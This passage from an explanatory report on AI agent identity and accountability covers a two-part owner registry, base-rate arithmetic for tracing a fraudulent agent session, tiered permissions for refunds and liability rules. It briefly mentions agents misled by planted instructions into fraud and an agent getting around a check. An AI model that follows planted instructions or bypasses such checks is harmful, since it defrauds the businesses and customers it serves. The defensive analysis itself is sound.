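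When the agent later contacts a service that requires proof, the connecting software uses the credential to create a new proof for that call. The service can check that the agent has a verified owner, and it keeps the proof as a record. Each service can set which calls require proof, so a shop, for example, could let any agent look at prices and require proof only for refunds.

If r is the reference number, the two halves are

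agent → r (held by the State Information Center)

r → name (held by the Ministry of Public Security)

Suppose a registered agent tricks a shop into paying £4,000. The shop gives its record to the police. A legal authority first orders the center to hand over the agent's r, then orders the ministry to look up the name linked to r. The table shows what each party can learn.

| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
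|---|---|---|
| The shop | The agent's address and the calls it made to the shop | The owner's name |
| Internet registry | The agent's address, public key and current location online | The owner's name and r |
| State Information Center | r, the owner's digital identifier and all of her agents | The owner's name |
| Ministry of Public Security | r and the owner's name | Which agents she has |
| Legal authority, after both orders | The agent and the owner's name | |

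A thief who broke into one database would get either names or agents, but could not match them. The shop does not have the name, so it cannot leak, sell or hand it over. Companies register their agents through a different body that holds business records, since companies' identities are mostly public.

### What people still have to trust

The main protection is that the two bodies keep their halves apart unless a legal authority properly orders otherwise. No technical measure enforces this separation. Both bodies belong to the same state, and He and colleagues say that Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. Officials can still obtain both halves, though they have to make two requests and leave two sets of records.

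Misuse could also be hard to detect. The center can log that it released a reference number, and the ministry can log that it looked one up. But no one can currently combine the logs to audit the whole search, because whoever did so would hold both halves. The system doesn't notify the owner. He and colleagues suggest time limits on tracing powers, published statistics and an independent oversight body with access to both logs, none of which the design includes.

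He and his colleagues compare their design with a cryptographic one in which at least k of n keyholders must cooperate to recover a name. With k = 3 and n = 5, for example, two dishonest keyholders could learn nothing. They concede that this would resist abuse better, but object that it would be hard to run for a whole country and that the state would probably appoint the keyholders anyway. It would also have required changes to the existing national identity service.

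The design answers only part of Flanagan's objection. It hides the owner's name from businesses, but an agent has the same public address everywhere, so an airline and a pharmacy could still compare what they know about it. If the agent books appointments for one household, its activity may reveal the owner without government help. The State Information Center can also see that several agents belong to the same person. It could build a profile covering all of them, and one order to the ministry would reveal the owner's name.

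Criminals could get around the system by paying someone else to pass the face scan, then registering any number of agents in that person's name. A trace would then lead to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect this to happen, because other systems that require real names have produced black markets in verified accounts.

A trace may also be less precise than the shop would like. Sub-agents that use the same connecting software share their parent's keys, so the proof identifies the group but not which sub-agent acted. The shared payment key causes the same problem on a larger scale. A shop also can't permanently ban an owner whose name it doesn't know, because she can register another agent. The State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents at once if authorised government agencies request it, but He and colleagues don't say which agencies may ask or how an owner could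 appeal.

Under this design, victims also have to rely on the authorities to act. A defrauded shop can't look up the owner itself, so if the police don't pursue a £4,000 fraud, the shop never learns the owner's name.

He and colleagues planned to launch the system publicly in the third quarter of 2026, and their paper has no measurements of how it works in use. Some of them are from the institutions that run the system, which outsiders can't inspect independently. To their credit, they argue that such a system is defensible only where courts effectively limit the state's power to trace people, and they don't claim that China meets this condition.

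They also expect the approach to work poorly across borders, because no international agreements yet recognise agent identities. They argue that a country with strong courts should grant tracing requests from a country without them only if the requests meet its own legal standards. A British shop cheated by an agent registered in China would need the Chinese authorities to make both lookups on its behalf.

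## How reliable identification must be at each tier

Investigators can trace an agent to a vendor's account by searching for planted marks, or to an owner through a register, but either method may identify the wrong account or owner. The harm from a mistake depends on the action taken in response. An innocent customer loses a few minutes if their chat is wrongly paused, but could lose their job if they are wrongly prosecuted.

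### One guilty session among 100,000

Suppose a vendor searches 100,000 sessions for the agent that tricked the shop, and exactly one of them is guilty. In the conversation tests described earlier, the search for planted marks had a recovery rate of 96.4% and a false-match rate of 1.5%. It would probably find the guilty session, but it would also match

99,999 × 0.015 ≈ 1,500

innocent ones. The chance that any one match is the guilty session is

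0.964 / (0.964 + 1,500) ≈ 0.06%

or about one in 1,560. The test works as well as it did in the laboratory, but guilty sessions are so rare that even a small error rate among the innocent ones swamps them.

*Who Owns This Agent?* treats matches as a ranked list for people to investigate, but it also reports results for stricter settings. With nine marks planted and six required for a match, the search recovered 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly flagged 0.20% of the others. In this example, the search would wrongly flag 200 sessions, and only about 0.4% of its matches would be correct. It would also miss the session being sought about one time in five.

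Searching fewer sessions helps more. If the time of the conversation and other evidence narrowed the search to 100 sessions, the original setting would produce about 1.5 false matches, and a match would be right 39% of the time.

Exact strings rarely produce false matches because a long random code almost never appears by chance, but they work only if the operator doesn't remove them.

### Testing the same sessions again

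The vendor could run three tests, each with newly chosen marks, and keep only the sessions that match every time. If the tests are independent, the expected number of false matches is

99,999 × 0.015³ ≈ 0.34

The guilty session passes all three with probability 0.964³, or about 0.896, so a match is now right

0.896 / (0.896 + 0.34) ≈ 73%

of the time. This assumes that the guilty session is in the vendor's logs at all. If there is only a 50% chance that the thief used this vendor, the figure falls to 57%.

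The tests' independence is doubtful because an innocent session that matches once may match again for the same reason. A long, emotional conversation, for example, gives the detector more to find in every test. Suppose all the false matches come from 2,000 such conversations, each with a 75% chance of matching on any one test. One test still flags 1,500 innocent sessions. Requiring a match on all three tests flags 2,000 × 0.75³, or about 844, and such a match is right only about 0.1% of the time.

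The researchers don't assume that the properties they use as marks occur independently. When they planted nine marks in a conversation and required five for a match, a search for a different set of marks matched it only 1.9% of the time. This suggests that new marks help, but it doesn't measure how often the same innocent session would match twice.

A different kind of evidence, such as a payment record or a stolen credential, is more useful than a third search of the same text. It can also mislead, but usually for different reasons.

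Large accounts need particular care because each session is another chance for a false match. If that chance is an independent 1.5% per session, an innocent business with 100 sessions in the search window has a 78% chance of at least one false match. A vendor that counted matching accounts instead of matching sessions would repeatedly suspect its largest customers.

### From an action to a person

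Finding the session is only part of the trace. Investigators have to connect the action to an agent, the agent to a session, the session to an account and the account to a person. If each link is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right

0.98⁴ ≈ 92%

of the time. Independence matters much less here than it did for repeated tests. Even if no two links ever failed together, the figure would still be 92%, and if they always failed together it would be 98%. One weak link does more damage. If the account-to-person link is right only 70% of the time because criminals use stolen accounts, the chain falls to about 66%.

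The 98% is an assumption, but British police data give some idea of how the last links fail. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees requests by police and other public bodies for data such as who was using a phone number or an internet address. IPCO's *Annual Report 2024* lists 1,730 reportable errors and 345,567 authorisations that year, a rate of 0.50%. Telecommunications companies were responsible for 360 of the errors, and public bodies for nearly all the rest. A wrong identifier accounted for 726 errors and a wrong time or date for 470. Many were simple mistakes, such as swapping two digits.

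An error rate of 0.5% per link would make a four-link chain right 98% of the time. But the British figure includes only errors that someone noticed, and some had nothing to do with identity. IPCO also says that connecting an internet address to a property or person remains the biggest risk of a serious error. To reduce that risk, the Home Office and its partners developed a strategy in 2017 that requires safety checks called peer reviews. In nine cases that IPCO investigated as potentially serious, police trying to help someone in danger went to the wrong address.

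Earlier mistakes had worse consequences. IPCO's first annual report found 24 serious errors in 2017. The Independent reported that police had searched homes and arrested innocent people, sometimes because of one wrong digit. Computer Weekly's *Innocent people arrested following surveillance blunders, IPCO reveals* says that internet and phone companies made some of the errors, so the police could have followed their own procedures and still arrested the wrong person.

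An error-free chain may still not lead to the culprit, because the registered owner may be a paid stand-in. He et al. therefore distinguish a "definite" principal from a responsible one.

### When to act on an identification

Let p be the probability that an identification is right. If the vendor acts on it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong accusation. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed culprit. The two are equal at

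p* = cost of a wrong accusation / (cost of a wrong accusation + cost of a missed culprit)

so the vendor should act only when p is above p*. The costs below are invented, except that the missed £4,000 is the shop's refund.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Cost if the culprit is missed | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one session and check it | £5 | £4,000 | 0.12% |
| Suspend a business's account | £50,000 | £40,000 | 56% |
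| Prosecute a person | Ten times the cost of a missed culprit | | 91% |

The original search, at 0.06%, doesn't justify even a pause, because the vendor's pause would cost innocent customers about £7,500 to prevent an expected loss of about £3,900. The stricter search misses more culprits but does justify a pause, which would cost innocent customers only about £1,000 and prevent an expected loss of £3,160.

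To suspend a business, the vendor would need about three independent tests, and 73% is enough only if the tests really are independent. The vendor could pause the session first while it looks for other evidence.

A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than calculating p*, and no one can quantify the harm of a wrongful conviction. The 91% figure only follows from treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a missed culprit. A four-link chain that is 98% reliable at each link would barely exceed it, even before considering whether the registered owner was a stand-in.

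The formula also doesn't show who is harmed by each error. A wrong suspension harms an innocent business, and a missed thief harms the shop. A vendor that suffers neither loss may set its threshold in the wrong place. If a wrong accusation ends the search, the real thief keeps stealing, so the formula should count those further losses too.

### Why checking before the action is easier

A payment service that checks a signature only has to verify one caller's claimed identity, not search 100,000 sessions for the one responsible. Forging a valid signature without the key is practically impossible, so the service misidentifies a caller mainly when agents share keys or someone steals one.

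A valid signature is much stronger evidence of who sent a request when the request arrives than after it turns out to be fraudulent. Suppose an operator's agents send a million signed requests a year, and thieves with stolen keys send another 100. A valid signature then identifies the real sender about 99.99% of the time. Now suppose the year's frauds are those 100 requests plus 50 that the operator's own agents sent because planted instructions misled them. Among the frauds, the signature identifies the real sender only a third of the time. A signature that was reliable enough for approving a refund is therefore too weak, by itself, to establish which agent sent a disputed one.

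The cost of a mistake is also different. If the service refuses an honest agent, the agent can usually try again with a better credential. The same reasoning gives the confidence that a service needs before it allows an action:

required confidence = cost of wrongly allowing / (cost of wrongly allowing + cost of wrongly refusing)

If wrongly refusing the £4,000 refund costs the shop £20 in staff time and goodwill, the shop needs to be 99.5% confident (4,000 / 4,020) that the request is genuine. For a £20 refund where a wrongful refusal costs £5, it needs to be 80% confident. Wrongly freezing an account costs perhaps £5, but wrongly refusing to freeze one could cost £4,000. The shop should therefore act on a freeze request even if it is far from sure who sent it, then have a person check.

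A credential can't provide all of that confidence, because it doesn't show whether someone has misled the agent. For the large refund, a person also has to confirm the customer's identity.

### What each tier needs

| Tier | Example | Identification before the action | Records needed afterwards | If identification is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Look up delivery times | None | The session, in case of abuse | Allow, but limit the number of requests |
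| Run after a check | Refund £20 | A credential for that agent, so that the shop can count its refunds | The instance, the order and the rule applied | Drop to the free tier, or ask a person |
| Ask a person | Refund £4,000 | The agent's own short-lived credential, the employee whose authority it uses and a verified customer | The whole delegation chain, the model version and what each agent read | Refuse until someone supplies it |
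| Never | Delete the audit log | None, because the answer is always no | Whoever tried | Refuse and record the attempt |

Refusal suits actions that can wait. Dropping to a lower tier suits an agent that may be honest and has something harmless to do, such as a customer's unregistered assistant. If an agent has already acted, for example by getting around the check, and the records don't show which system was responsible, the fallback is to hold the registered owner answerable. That possibility shouldn't be a reason to let an unidentified agent send £4,000, because the shop might never find the owner.

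*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. This makes sense for the shop's refund tools, but it would also block unregistered assistants that only read its opening hours.

The shop must also decide how often to ask for proof. He et al. describe systems that ask once per session, for each call or for each message. Asking more often ties more actions to an agent, but also gives the service a fuller record of the agent's behaviour. Cancelling a credential has no effect until the next check, so the shop should require fresh proof for every refund. An agent with a cancelled credential could still read the opening hours, which does no harm.

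### Whether owner liability is enough

Under strict liability, an owner pays for harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. If the shop must pay whichever of its agents sent the £4,000 to a thief, the customer doesn't need to know which one did it. On this view, identifying the exact system is an unnecessary expense.

The law already holds companies responsible for what their employees do on the job. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) suggests that treating AI agents the same way could remove one reason to replace people with software, because a company couldn't escape liability by blaming the agent's autonomy. The paper also cites an American judge's 1944 argument that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its customers. The EU is applying strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026. But product liability usually falls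 on makers and sellers, so it may not apply to a shop that only uses an agent.

Strict liability is most useful when records are missing. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar David Vladeck's argument that it may be the only stable way to allocate responsibility for advanced AI. The paper favors examining how people and agents shared control of a task, but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when there is no evidence of how control was shared. An owner that must pay regardless of fault also has a reason to give each agent its own key and keep good logs, which it needs to prevent the next loss.

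But someone still has to find the owner. He and colleagues point out that a victim can see everything an anonymous agent does and still have no one to sue. Strict liability also raises p*, because it makes a false match more harmful. A wrongly identified business can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. It has to show that its agents didn't do it, which requires detailed records of what each one did.

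Owners may respond by hiding, since anyone who risks liability for an agent, even an honest user, would prefer its actions to be hard to trace, as Arbel and colleagues observe. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that people may use anonymous shell companies to conceal their control of an agent, and that an agent can keep running after its owner dies.

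More than one owner may be involved. Suppose a customer's assistant passes false information to the shop's support agent, and a fault in the vendor's model makes the agent believe it. A court could make the shop pay the victim first, but to recover a fair share from the other owners, the shop would need to know what each system did. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in a July 2026 statement that English private law can generally deal with accidental AI harm, but left open how to attribute damage when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to it.

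Some versions of strict liability depend on knowing exactly which system acted. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is liable regardless of fault. A user who knew an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be responsible for the harm. But the paper objects that an agent may never have misbehaved before, so its user would have no way to know it was dangerous. A court would need that particular agent's history to apply such a rule, and a shop whose three agents share a key may not have a separate history for each.

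Owner liability is therefore enough to compensate a customer when the operator is known and can pay. The shop still needs another way to find out which agent to suspend and what to repair. Penalising agents directly, as Arbel and colleagues propose, would also require thick identity. Because a registered owner may have no money, a service that plans to rely on the owner should ask for insurance or a deposit before it lets an agent use the higher tiers.
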